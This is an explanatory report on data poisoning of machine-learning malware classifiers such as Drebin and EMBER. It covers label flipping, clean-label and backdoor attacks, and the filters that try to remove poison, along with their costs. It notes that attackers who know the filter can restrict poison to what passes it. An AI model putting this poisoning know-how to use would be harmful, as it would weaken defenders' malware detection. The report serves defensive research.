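# Filtering poisoned training data for malware classifiers, and why it fails against attackers who know the pipeline

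## What does filtering protect a malware classifier from, and what can an attacker know?

A malware classifier is a program that sorts files into malicious and benign using rules that a learning algorithm derived from labelled examples. It supplements an older method, in which an analyst studies a malicious file and writes a signature, a pattern that matches the file and its near copies. Writing signatures takes labour, and attackers evade them by encrypting or repacking their files. The volume of malware is also large. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks and defences, cites the antivirus company Kaspersky's count of 33.4 million unique malicious files for 2020.

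A malware classifier learns from files that come from the outside world, and some of the people who supply them write malware. An attacker can therefore try to damage the classifier by planting files in its training data. A defender can try to find and remove those files before training, which security researchers call sanitising, or filtering, the data. Li and colleagues concluded that sanitising works against attackers who know nothing or only part of the defender's system, but fails against attackers who know all of it. This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as knowing part of the system.

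### Files, features, labels, retraining

He, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems*, divide the life of a malware classifier into four stages. The developer first collects files, either from public sources such as Google Play and VirusTotal (a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus engines) or from the company's own security products. A feature extractor then turns each file into a list of numbers. A learning algorithm fits a model to those numbers and the files' labels. Finally, the developer deploys the model on phones, computers or servers, where it classifies new files. Because malware keeps changing, developers periodically add newly confirmed samples to the collection and retrain, so a file that an attacker releases may later become training data.

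Drebin, a detector for Android apps that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues presented in *Drebin* (2014), is about as simple as such a system gets. It never runs the app. It reads the manifest, in which an app declares the permissions it wants and the components it contains, and the disassembled code. From these it collects eight sets of strings, among them requested permissions, suspicious system calls and network addresses. The authors' collection contained roughly 545,000 different strings. Each app becomes a vector with one place per string, holding 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not. A linear support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two classes, gives each string *s* a weight $w_s$. The app's score is then just a sum:

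$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

Drebin flags an app as malware if its score exceeds a threshold. For FakeInstaller, a family of apps that secretly send expensive text messages, a call named sendSMS had a weight of 1.12 and the permission to send messages had a weight of 0.84. The evaluation used 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, with two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. Drebin detected 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the benign apps.

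Arp and colleagues also tested how well their detector learned new malware families. They removed one family at a time from a training set of about 85,000 files, then put ten of its samples back. Adding those ten samples raised average detection of the family by more than 25 percent. They saw this as good news, because it meant a detector could catch up with a new family quickly. But a model that learns so much from ten ordinary files can probably also learn something from ten planted ones, which is a reason to take poisoning seriously.

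The usual test bed for Windows is *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a public set of features from 1.1 million program files. The training part holds 300,000 malicious, 300,000 benign and 300,000 unlabelled files. The features include the file's size, header fields, imported functions, sections, how often each byte value occurs and some statistics on its text strings. Because the number of possible function names is unlimited, a hashing step assigns each name to one of a fixed number of bins. Each file is represented by 2,351 numbers. The baseline model adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees leave. It detected about 93% of malware while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of benign files.

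Feature counts differ between EMBER papers because a later version added a group of features for the file's data directories, bringing the total to 2,381 (*Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*, 2022). *EMBER2024* (2025) is a newer benchmark, but *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still uses a classifier trained on the 2018 data.

Tampering with a file affects Drebin and EMBER vectors differently. Adding one unused permission to an Android app may change a single 0 to a 1 in its Drebin vector, while appending data to a Windows program changes the size, byte counts and entropy figures in its EMBER vector all at once. Researchers call the set of possible vectors the feature space and the set of actual files the problem space. An attack computed in the feature space is a threat only if some working file produces the desired vector.

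The labels mostly come from other antivirus products. Arp and colleagues sent every app to VirusTotal and labelled it malicious if at least two of ten scanners detected it. Anderson and Roth used a stricter rule, labelling a file malicious only if more than 40 vendors reported it and benign only if none did. They conceded that this makes EMBER a relatively easy dataset. Analysts did not examine each file in either case, so if the engines are wrong about a file, its label in the training set is wrong too.

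### Evasion and the kinds of poisoning

An evasion attack changes a malicious file until the trained classifier labels it benign. Against Drebin, the attacker can add strings with negative weights until the sum of the file's weights falls below the threshold. A poisoning attack changes the classifier itself through its training data. The defender means to train on a clean set $D$, but the attacker contributes a set $P$, and the defender unknowingly trains on $D \cup P$. The attack succeeds if the resulting classifier labels the attacker's chosen files benign. Filtering the training data doesn't prevent evasion, which works even against a classifier trained only on clean data.

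Poisoning comes in several kinds, and they call for different things from a filter.

**Label flipping** gives training samples the wrong label without changing the files. In *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration*, Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues (2021) flipped labels at random in one attack and in only one of the two classes in another. They report damage to logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The attacker needs some control over the labels, whether by tampering with the database or by causing antivirus engines to mislabel files.

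In a **clean-label attack**, the attacker does not control the labels and does not need to. Li and colleagues describe one such attack, by Suciu and co-workers, on Drebin. The attacker starts with a benign app whose features already resemble those of a particular piece of malware, adds features to bring the two closer, and lets VirusTotal label the result. The app is still benign, so a benign label is correct. A classifier trained on such apps learns to treat that region of the feature space as benign, and so misses the malware.

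A **backdoor** makes a model give the attacker's chosen label to files that contain a trigger, a pattern the attacker can put into any file later. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explain in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a general survey of poisoning, that the trigger and the chosen label are strongly correlated in the poisoned samples, so the model learns to predict the label from the trigger. According to He and colleagues, the SBV attack by Tian and co-workers cut detection of malware carrying the trigger to nearly 0% after poisoning as little as 0.01% of the benign class.

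Other attacks go after **overall accuracy**, so that the detector becomes useless to its owner. Muñoz-González and co-workers attacked Windows detectors in this way by searching for the poison that does the most harm. Li and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\max_{P} \; L(\theta', T) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, D \cup P)$$

Here $L$ is the error of a model, $T$ is the set of files on which the attacker wants errors, and $\theta'$ is the parameters the defender learns from the poisoned data. To evaluate a candidate $P$, the attacker has to work out what the defender would learn from it. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so attackers simplify it, for instance by assuming that the classifier is linear.

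These kinds of attack overlap. SBV is both a backdoor and a clean-label attack, while another backdoor that He and colleagues describe depends on poisoned apps being wrongly labelled benign. The same survey lists only one early malware paper, from 2014, on wrecking overall accuracy. The work of Muñoz-González and co-workers shows that this count is too low, but research has clearly leaned towards backdoors. Backdoors are also harder to notice. Testing on ordinary files reveals a collapse in accuracy but not a good backdoor, which leaves results on those files unchanged.

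### What counts as sanitising

Li and colleagues define sanitising as applying a function, flag, that returns yes if a file is adversarial and no otherwise. They call a file adversarial if somebody crafted it to get malware past the detector or to help other files do so. The definition covers both a deployed detector that sets aside suspicious incoming files and a developer who screens a collection before training. This report is about the second case, in which the developer then drops or relabels the flagged files.

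The survey's definition needs a small change to apply to training data, because its function takes only the file as input. Label flipping leaves the file untouched, so the same app can be a good training sample with one label and poison with the other. A filter must therefore check the file and its label together to catch label flipping. Clean-label attacks are difficult to filter for a different reason, which is that the label provides no evidence of poisoning.

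Few filters are designed for malware from the start. He et al. found no defence designed for the dataset stage of a malware detector. The defences researchers had tried against poisoning came mostly from other fields and acted at later stages.

### Five things an attacker may know

Security papers usually classify attackers as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Li and colleagues replace these three categories with five numbers, one for each thing the defender controls.

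| | What the attacker may know | Values |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | The training set | Share of it that the attacker has, from 0 to 1 |
| $a_2$ | The defence technique | 0 or 1 |
| $a_3$ | The feature set | Share of the features known, from 0 to 1 |
| $a_4$ | The learning algorithm, with its parameters and settings | Degree of knowledge, from 0 to 1 |
| $a_5$ | The classifier's responses to queries | 0 if limited, 1 if unlimited |

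A black-box attacker is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), a white-box attacker is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and every other attacker is grey-box. Even a black-box attacker can learn a little, because a zero in the last entry means limited queries, not none. If each entry could only be 0 or 1, there would be thirty kinds of grey-box attacker, but there are more because three of the entries can take any value in between.

Grey-box attackers also can't always be ranked by strength. The survey gives Muñoz-González and co-workers' grey-box attacker the vector (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), meaning that the attacker has the training set and the features, and trains a surrogate model to stand in for the defender's classifier. Chen and co-workers' poisoning attack on Android detectors includes a version with the vector (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), whose attacker knows the algorithm and can query at will but has none of the training files or features.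 Each attacker knows something the other doesn't, so a filter that stops one won't necessarily stop the other. A claim that a defence "works against grey-box attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without the vectors.

Other papers define the levels of attacker knowledge differently. For Ramirez and colleagues, a grey-box attacker may have the features, the model and the training data, but does not know the defence. Cinà and colleagues point out that the usual "black-box" poisoning attack, in which the attacker builds a surrogate model and transfers the poison to the real target, assumes partial knowledge of the data or the model. In the five-number scheme, this is a grey-box attack. Perfect knowledge, as defined by He and colleagues, means having the dataset, the feature extractor and the classifier. Their scheme doesn't cover filters, so an attacker with "perfect knowledge" may not know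 about the one in use.

For a filter, the entry that matters most is whether the attacker knows the filter itself. Suppose a defender trains the published EMBER baseline on the published data and adds a secret filter. Anyone can download the features, labels, extraction code and training recipe, then build a copy of the model and query it without limit. Using only public material, the attacker knows everything except the filter, which is (1, 0, 1, 1, 1). Such an attacker can compute very damaging poison but has no particular reason to make it look ordinary, so a filter that removes unusual samples may well remove it.

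When $a_2$ is 1 instead of 0, the attacker knows the filter and can add it to the search as a constraint, looking for the most damaging $P$ only among samples for which flag returns no. The set of all samples that a filter lets through is its feasible set. An attacker who doesn't know the filter can only hope that the poison falls in this set. The grey-box versions of the attacks by Muñoz-González and by Chen both have $a_2 = 0$, so neither attacker could constrain the search in this way.

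Still, $a_2$ is a crude measure. It is 1 if the attacker knows the technique and 0 if not, with no value in between for an attacker who knows the type of filter but not its threshold. Many filters also learn what "normal" looks like from the training data, so an attacker with $a_2 = 1$ and $a_1 = 0$ knows the rule but has to guess the numbers in it. Knowledge of the defence matters most, but an attacker needs the knowledge recorded in the other entries to make full use of it.

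### Measuring the attack and the filter

The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker supplied or altered. Rates vary widely between papers, and the denominator sometimes differs too. Ramirez and colleagues mention a customary ceiling of 30% of all samples. SBV's 0.01% is a share of the benign class alone, and would be 30 files in a dataset the size of EMBER.

The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's target files that the poisoned classifier labels benign. It needs to be compared with the share that an unpoisoned classifier misses. EMBER's model misses about 7% of malware at its strict threshold without any attack, so a 7% success rate on ordinary malware would not show that the poisoning had any effect. For attacks on overall accuracy, the natural measure is the drop in accuracy on clean test files.

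The filter's error rates are separate from the classifier's. Its true-positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Suppose an attacker supplied 1% of EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, and the filter has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% (invented but plausible figures). The filter would remove 5,400 of the 6,000 poisoned files, along with 29,700 clean ones, so about 85% of the files it removed would be clean. The remaining 600 poisoned files would make up roughly 0.1% of the filtered training set, down from 1%.

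That is probably good enough against random label flipping, but 600 files are more than enough for a backdoor that needs 30, if they still carry the trigger. Losing the clean files that the filter removes may also matter. If the ten samples from which Drebin learned to detect a new malware family had looked odd enough for the filter to flag, Drebin would not have learned to detect that family.

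## How does a filter decide which training samples to remove?

Most filters give every training sample a score for how unusual it looks and remove the samples with the highest scores. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe the general procedure. The defender first summarises the whole training set, for example by averaging the files in each class. A formula compares each sample $x$, with its label $y$, to that summary and returns a score $s(x, y)$. The defender then picks a threshold $\tau_y$ for each class, often one that removes a fixed share such as the top 5%, and trains on what remains. The feasible set of such a filter is

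$$\mathcal{F} = \{(x, y) : s(x, y) < \tau_y\}$$

Koh and colleagues also explain why a defender would expect poison to look unusual. A poisoned sample that closely resembles clean data has roughly the same effect on the classifier as the clean data, so the attacker has to supply something different. This argument is reasonable for one sample but weaker for several thousand, which may each differ only slightly from clean files while all shifting the classifier in the same direction. The procedure is also somewhat circular, because the defender computes the summary from clean and poisoned samples together.

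### Distance from other samples

The simplest scores measure how far a sample lies from others with the same label. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, define two of them. Let $\mu_y$ be the centroid of class $y$, meaning the average of its feature vectors, and $\mu_{-y}$ the centroid of the other class. Then

$$s_{\text{sphere}}(x, y) = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2 \qquad s_{\text{slab}}(x, y) = \left| \langle x - \mu_y, \; \mu_y - \mu_{-y} \rangle \right|$$

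The sphere score is a file's ordinary distance from the centroid of its labelled class. The slab score uses only the distance along the line joining the two centroids, multiplied by the distance between them. Suppose there are two features, with the benign centroid at (0, 0) and the malicious one at (10, 0). A benign-labelled file at (0, 8) has a sphere score of 8 and a slab score of 0. Another at (6, 0), more than halfway to the malicious centroid, has a sphere score of 6 and a slab score of 6 × 10 = 60. With thresholds of 7 and 50, the sphere filter removes only the file at (0, 8), and the slab filter removes only the one at (6, 0).

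On real malware features the difference is substantial. A Drebin vector contains only zeros and ones, so the squared sphere score of an app works out as

$$\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_y \rVert^2 + \sum_{s \in x} (1 - 2\mu_{y,s})$$

where $\mu_{y,s}$ is the share of apps in the class that contain string $s$. A string that almost no other app contains adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one that almost every app contains subtracts nearly 1. The sphere filter therefore removes apps with many rare strings, whether or not those strings have anything to do with malware. The slab filter gives little weight to strings that are equally common in both classes. It is a better test for flipped labels, since a malicious app with a benign label usually lies close to the wrong centroid.

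Both filters need the centroids of the clean data, which the defender doesn't have. If poison makes up 2% of the benign class, the centroid the defender computes lies 2% of the way from the clean files' centroid to the poison's. Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee good results on two easy image datasets with up to 5% poison, but not with 30%. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) avoids the problem by computing the filtering rule from an initial dataset that it assumes is clean and that the attacker cannot modify. This is harder to arrange for malware because software changes, and much of this year's legitimate software would look odd compared with a trusted collection from two years ago.

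A centroid also poorly describes a class that contains browsers, printer drivers and games. The nearest-neighbour filter instead scores each sample by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 5$ in the experiments of Koh and colleagues. A file in a small but compact group gets a low score even if the group is far from everything else. The method relies on poison being isolated, so with $k = 5$, six nearly identical files pass whether or not they are poisoned. KuafuDet, an Android detector, also filters by similarity.

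### How badly the model fits a sample

A loss filter trains a model on all the data, poison included, and removes the samples that the model fits worst. Koh and colleagues use the hinge loss of a linear classifier,

$$s_{\text{loss}}(x, y) = \max(0, \; 1 - y f(x))$$

with $y = 1$ for malware and $y = -1$ for benign files. Take a FakeInstaller app whose only strings with any weight are the two that Drebin weighted 1.12 and 0.84, and let the threshold for malware be zero. Its score $f(x)$ is 1.96. Labelled as malware it has a loss of 0, and labelled as benign it has a loss of 2.96, so the filter would probably remove it in the second case.

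Removing the samples with the highest loss works if the model has learned mostly from clean data and so fits the poison badly. If there is enough poison for the model to fit it, the loss on poisoned samples falls and clean samples may stand out instead. Trim, a filter for regression (predicting a number instead of a class), partly deals with this problem. As *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) explains, Trim fits a model to a subset of the data, computes the error on every training point, refits on the points with the smallest errors, and repeats until the result settles. Each round should reduce the poison's influence on the model used to filter it, provided the first fit wasn't too bad.

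In a backdoor attack, poisoned samples can instead have lower loss than clean ones, because the trigger is an easy pattern that a neural network may learn sooner. Anti-Backdoor Learning, one of the methods in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), treats samples with unusually low loss early in training as the likely poison, and later makes the model unlearn them. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect therefore doesn't know whether to remove the samples with the highest loss or the lowest.

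A sample can also have high loss because the model is too simple to fit it. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) compared ways of finding wrong labels in app data, including one that flags samples whose labels disagree with a logistic regression. Because logistic regression is linear, that method flags anything a linear model cannot represent, even when the label is right. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) describes Differential Training, a malware method by Xu and co-workers that computes losses on differently processed versions of the dataset and looks for anomalies among them, rather than relying on one model's loss. According to the same paper, methods from other fields often work poorly on malware because the feature space has many dimensions and a complicated structure.

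### Patterns shared by a group of samples

Poisoned samples with the same trigger have something in common, and a filter can look for that common pattern instead of judging files one at a time. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, do this with the internal representation of a neural network, the list of numbers that a late layer computes for an input. The defender trains a network on the poisoned data and, for each class, collects the representation $R(x_i)$ of every sample and subtracts the class average $\bar{R}$. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, then finds the direction $v$ in which these centred vectors vary most. The score of a sample is its squared projection on that direction:

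$$s_{\text{spectral}}(x_i) = \left( \langle R(x_i) - \bar{R}, \; v \rangle \right)^2$$

The defender removes the highest scores and trains again from scratch.

The method depends on poisoned and clean samples forming two well-separated groups, so that the direction of greatest variation points from one group to the other. Tran and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the filter to separate them. If poison is a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and neither group has variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the squared distance between the groups' averages must be at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. This guarantee gets much weaker as the poison gets rarer, because the required distance grows. At 5% poison, the averages have to be about $11\sigma$ apart, and at 0.01%, the rate of the SBV backdoor, they have to be about $245\sigma$ apart. Tran and colleagues didn't try to find the best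 constants, and the filter can work even when the condition isn't met.

In tests on small photographs, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 were enough to create a backdoor, and the filter removed many of them and often all. The filter failed when run on the raw pixels because it relied on the network to amplify the trigger. The network did this because the trigger was so useful for predicting the label.

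The EMBER baseline uses decision trees, which have no such internal layer. Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, therefore ran the spectral filter on the 32 most important features of the benign files. They also tried two other filters on those features.

Severi and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of samples without needing to know how many there are. They expected files with the same trigger values to form a tight cluster, so they removed samples from each cluster with a probability that depended on how well they fitted into it. This filter treats dense grouping as a sign of poisoning, whereas the nearest-neighbour filter treats it as a sign that samples are clean. Benign software also forms dense clusters, which the researchers found hard to tell apart from the attacker's.

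The other was an isolation forest. It builds many trees that split the data at random, choosing a random feature and a random cut-off each time, and counts how many splits it takes to separate a sample from all the others. If $h(x)$ is the average count and $c$ the count to be expected for a dataset of that size, the usual score is

$$s_{\text{forest}}(x) = 2^{-h(x)/c}$$

An isolation forest splits the data on randomly picked features and gives a score near 1 to samples that it isolates in few splits. When it used only the 32 chosen features, the forest sometimes found every poisoned file, but on the full set of features it found only about 1% of them. The triggers changed at most 17 of EMBER's more than 2,300 features, so a tree that picks features at random probably seldom splits on one of them. Using the smaller set requires the defender to guess correctly that the attacker will use important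 features.

Koh and colleagues test another filter that uses singular value decomposition, but in almost the opposite way to spectral signatures. They assume that clean data varies mainly in a few directions and remove samples with a large component *outside* those directions. A trigger that creates the strongest direction in the data would raise a sample's spectral signature score and might lower its score under this filter.

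### What happens when the sample joins the training set

All the scores so far measure how a sample looks. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed measuring the harm it does. In the attack they studied, the attacker sent emails full of ordinary dictionary words so that the victim's spam filter, SpamBayes, would learn to associate those words with spam. The filter became useless when these emails made up 1% of its training messages.

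Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests one email $q$ at a time. The defender draws a small training set $A_k$ of 20 messages and a validation set $V_k$ of 50, trains once without $q$ and once with it, and counts the mistakes $e$ on the validation set each time. Five repetitions give the average impact:

$$I(q) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \left[ e(A_k \cup \{q\}, V_k) - e(A_k, V_k) \right]$$

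If training on the email causes the classifier to make too many extra mistakes, the defender drops it. The training sets are small because one email can noticeably change what a classifier learns from a set of 21, but usually not from a set of hundreds of thousands.

Nelson and colleagues tested 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam messages reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between those figures caught all the attacks without a false alarm. The researchers called the experiments preliminary, and the attack was crude, since an email containing much of the English dictionary is bound to have a large effect.

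RONI failed against poisoned emails that targeted one future message, because the harm showed up on that message and not on the validation set. It would probably miss a good malware backdoor for the same reason, since such a backdoor leaves results on clean validation files unchanged. The test is also slow for large collections. If each file is tested against five reusable baseline models, with one extra training run per test, 600,000 EMBER files would need three million small training runs.

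### Votes from models trained on different data

A model trained on poisoned data is unreliable at identifying the poisoned samples. For example, network anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else, so if the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. To clean the training data for these detectors, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, trained many models, each on traffic from a different time period.

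They divided 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a "micro-model" on each. Every micro-model then labelled each packet $p$ in a further 100 hours of traffic, with $L_i(p) = 1$ if model $i$ found the packet abnormal and 0 otherwise. The packet's score is a weighted share of the votes,

$$s_{\text{vote}}(p) = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(p)$$

where $W$ is the sum of the weights $w_i$. The weights are either all equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. Packets with scores above a threshold $V$ don't go into the final training set.

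This works if attacks are rare and short-lived. A worm that appears for an afternoon corrupts one or two micro-models, and the rest still classify it as abnormal. With equal weights, the filter removes the attack as long as the share of corrupted models is below $1 - V$, which is 65% at a threshold of $V = 0.35$.

When Cretu and colleagues trained a detector called Anagram on the raw traffic, it caught none of the attack packets on any of three servers. After they sanitised the traffic, it caught all of them, with false alarms on at most 0.34% of packets. Another detector, Payl, caught between 0% and 64% of attack packets before sanitising and between 61% and 87% after. However, the test data held only 250 attack packets, all from attacks on the same forum software, and the results used a threshold that maximised detection. A planted packet that appeared in every slice broke the assumption,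 and Anagram's detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%. Cretu and colleagues suggested that sites share their models of abnormal traffic, since an attacker would find it harder to poison all the sites for the same length of time.

The developer of a malware classifier could slice a collection by the date each file first appeared. The main danger would then be slow, steady poisoning. A sudden wave of files from a new malware family would look much like one of Cretu's short-lived attacks, and the older models would not have been trained on any files from that family.

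Later methods compare predictions from different models rather than from different times. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) mentions filters based on ensemble disagreement and on nested training, which is used against clean-label attacks. MalWhiteout, by Bai and co-workers, combines an ensemble with confident learning, a technique that compares labels with the probabilities a model predicts. Combining models can make a filter much more effective. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), a single model of the data's distribution filtered out 25% of heavily modified files, while an ensemble filtered out 95.6%. The ensemble also removed 15.5% of the clean data.

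### Correcting the label instead

If an attacker has flipped a label, the file may still be useful. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) relabels such samples instead of removing them. The algorithm finds each sample's $k$ nearest neighbours and, if a large enough share of them have the same label, gives the sample that label.

The algorithm assumes that attackers flip labels far from the boundary between the classes, where a wrong label does the most damage and nearly all neighbouring samples are labelled correctly. Close to the boundary, it also relabels unpoisoned samples. According to the paper, these errors should be about equally common in both classes and so do limited harm. That is doubtful for malware, because one class may be much larger, as in Drebin, and because some legitimate programs, such as remote-control tools, behave much like malicious ones.

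When a clean-label attacker makes a benign app resemble malware, most of the app's neighbours are malicious, so the relabelling algorithm labels it malicious. The new label is false, but the attack on that sample has failed. Deep k-NN, a related filter, removes such samples instead of relabelling them. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) call it a strong baseline against clean-label attacks on images.

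### What the defender needs

All these filters require the defender to have something extra, and to choose at least one number without knowing the right value.

| Filter | Data or model needed | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere, slab | Class centroids, ideally from clean data | Share of each class to remove |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Sensible distances between files | $k$ and the share to remove |
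| Training loss | A model that hasn't fitted the poison | Share to remove |
| Spectral signatures | A trained network, or a good choice of features | Upper bound on the amount of poison |
| Clustering | A good choice of features | Minimum cluster size and density |
| Isolation forest | A good choice of features | Share of samples to treat as anomalous |
| RONI | Labelled validation files and many trainings | Largest tolerable impact |
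| Micro-models | Dated samples over a long period | Slice length and $V$ |
| Neighbour relabelling | Neighbours with mostly correct labels | $k$ and the required majority |

The amount of poison is the hardest number for a defender to know. Tran and colleagues assume an upper bound and remove 1.5 times that many samples from every class. With a bound of 6,000 files, a defender using EMBER would remove 9,000 benign and 9,000 malicious files, and at least 12,000 of those would be clean. Utomo and colleagues set their isolation forest to treat 2% of samples as anomalous in experiments with 1% poison, which is a closer estimate than a real defender is likely to get.

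Clean reference data would help with several of these choices, but it is hard to obtain. Han and colleagues report that existing defences for images assume anything from 100 verified clean examples to 20% of the training set, or 120,000 files for EMBER. They also cite tests by Zeng and co-workers in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. One of the five did worse than guessing with a single poisoned image among 100.

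Checking files for malware doesn't remove this risk, because an analyst who checks only whether a program is malicious will approve a benign one that carries a trigger. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, compares new samples with a small set of both clean and confirmed poisoned samples. Against three attacks on small photographs, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded under 2% of the training data. An anti-malware company might obtain confirmed poisoned samples by investigating an attack, but only after the attack has happened.

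### What a filter costs

The invented filter from the previous section, which caught 90% of poison and flagged 5% of clean files, removed 35,100 files to get rid of 5,400 poisoned ones. In general, if $p$ is the poison rate, $t$ the share of poison that the filter catches and $u$ the share of clean samples that it flags, then

$$\text{poison among removed} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)u} \qquad \text{poison rate after} = \frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)(1-u)}$$

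When poison is rare, only a small fraction of the files removed are poisoned, even if the filter is good. For at least half of the removed files to be poisoned, this filter could flag at most 0.9% of clean files, but it flags 5%. If the attacker supplied only 30 files, it would remove 27 of them along with about 30,000 clean ones.

With many filters, the defender decides in advance how much data to remove, so the rate of false alarms isn't fixed. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), for example, tests filters by removing the top 5% of each class. Suppose a training set has 300,000 files labelled benign and 300,000 labelled malicious, and a perfect filter ranks all 6,000 poisoned files at the top of the benign class. Removing 5% of each class would also remove 9,000 clean benign files and 15,000 malicious ones. If the data contained no poison, the defender would lose 30,000 clean files.

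Severi and colleagues measured real losses on EMBER, with 6,000 poisoned benign files, 1% of the training set. For one of their triggers, against a tree-based classifier, the filters removed these numbers of files:

| Filter | Poisoned files | Clean benign files | Poison among removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 3.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 2.1% |
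| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 35% |

The isolation forest did very well here, but much less well against a trigger designed to blend in. The spectral filter removed the files with the top 15% of scores and caught 962 poisoned ones, while randomly removing 15% of the files labeled benign would have caught about 900.

Filters tend to remove unusual files, because almost every score goes up when a file is unlike the others. This does more harm than removing files at random, since a classifier with 600,000 clean files would hardly be affected by losing a random 5% of them. A specialised engineering program with few users lies far from the benign centroid and has no close neighbours. The first samples of a new malware family are also isolated, and the model may fit them badly because it has seen so few. Cretu and colleagues removed rare but harmless traffic on purpose because they wanted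 a model of regular behaviour, whereas a malware classifier needs some of its rare examples.

Drebin learned a new malware family from ten samples, and a filter that removes unusual samples could easily discard all ten. A training set with two thirds of Drebin's malware has about 3,700 malicious apps, so a filter that removes 5% of them discards about 185. If the filter chose those 185 at random, they would include an average of only 0.5 of the ten samples. Removing rare legitimate software may also cause the detector to raise more false alarms on such programs.

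Sending flagged files to an analyst instead of deleting them would avoid much of this damage, but at ten minutes per file, the 35,100 files in the invented example would take 5,850 hours. Automatic relabelling takes no analyst time but can do more harm than deletion. If the first ten samples of a new malware family resemble a legitimate remote-control tool, their neighbours will mostly be benign, so the filter will relabel them as benign and the classifier will be trained to accept the family.

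## Where does the claim about black-box, grey-box and white-box attackers come from?

Li, Li and colleagues (2020) claimed in *SoK*, the first preprint of their survey, that sanitising works against black-box and grey-box attackers but not against white-box ones. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey paper common in computer security.) They rewrote much of the survey before it appeared in a journal in November 2021, but kept the claim in their list of main observations. In the preprints' discussion of defences, they make a slightly narrower claim about sanitising adversarial files "as outliers", which means flagging files because they look unusual. They cite no experiment for either half of the claim.

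In the 2020 preprint, Li and colleagues do analyse the literature statistically. They trained a random forest on a table of 20 defences to find what best predicts the kind of security a defence achieves, and the type of defence mattered most. This analysis can't be the source of the claim, because its 14 inputs describe the defence, its assumptions and what the defender knows about the attacker, but not what the attacker knows about the defender. When discussing the result, though, they remark that sanitising usually works against large manipulations, which a defender could detect as outliers. Presumably they thought that a white-box attacker could avoid such conspicuous changes.

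That argument is reasonable, but it isn't an experimental result, so any experimental support has to come from the defences they reviewed. The revised preprint of September 2021 lists 23 defences and classifies four of them as sanitising.

### Four defences, one of them against poisoning

Smutz and Stavrou's defence is an ensemble of classifiers that vote on whether a PDF file is malicious. The ensemble labels the file benign if at most a quarter of them vote "malicious", malicious if at least three quarters do, and uncertain otherwise. A disguised file that fools only some of the classifiers therefore still attracts attention.

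Dang and co-workers lowered the score at which a PDF detector classifies a file as malicious and limited the number of queries. Both changes hamper a genetic-algorithm attack, which alters a malicious file in many ways, queries the detector with each version and continues from the most promising ones.

Yang and co-workers trained an extra detector to recognise Android apps that an attacker has altered. The detector learns from the attacker's manipulations, so the defender has to know them in advance. Li and colleagues consider this hard in practice.

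Only KuafuDet deals with poisoning. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. KuafuDet looks for disguised malware in the training set and relabels it.

Li and colleagues assign each attack a knowledge vector (training set, defence, features, algorithm, responses), in which an entry marked "any" can take any value.

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's knowledge |
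|---|---|---|
| Smutz and Stavrou (PDF) | Gradient-based evasion | (1, 0, any, any, 0) |
| | Mimicry of benign files | (1, 0, any, any, 0) |
| | Reverse mimicry | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Dang and co-workers (PDF) | Genetic algorithm | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| | Hill climbing | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
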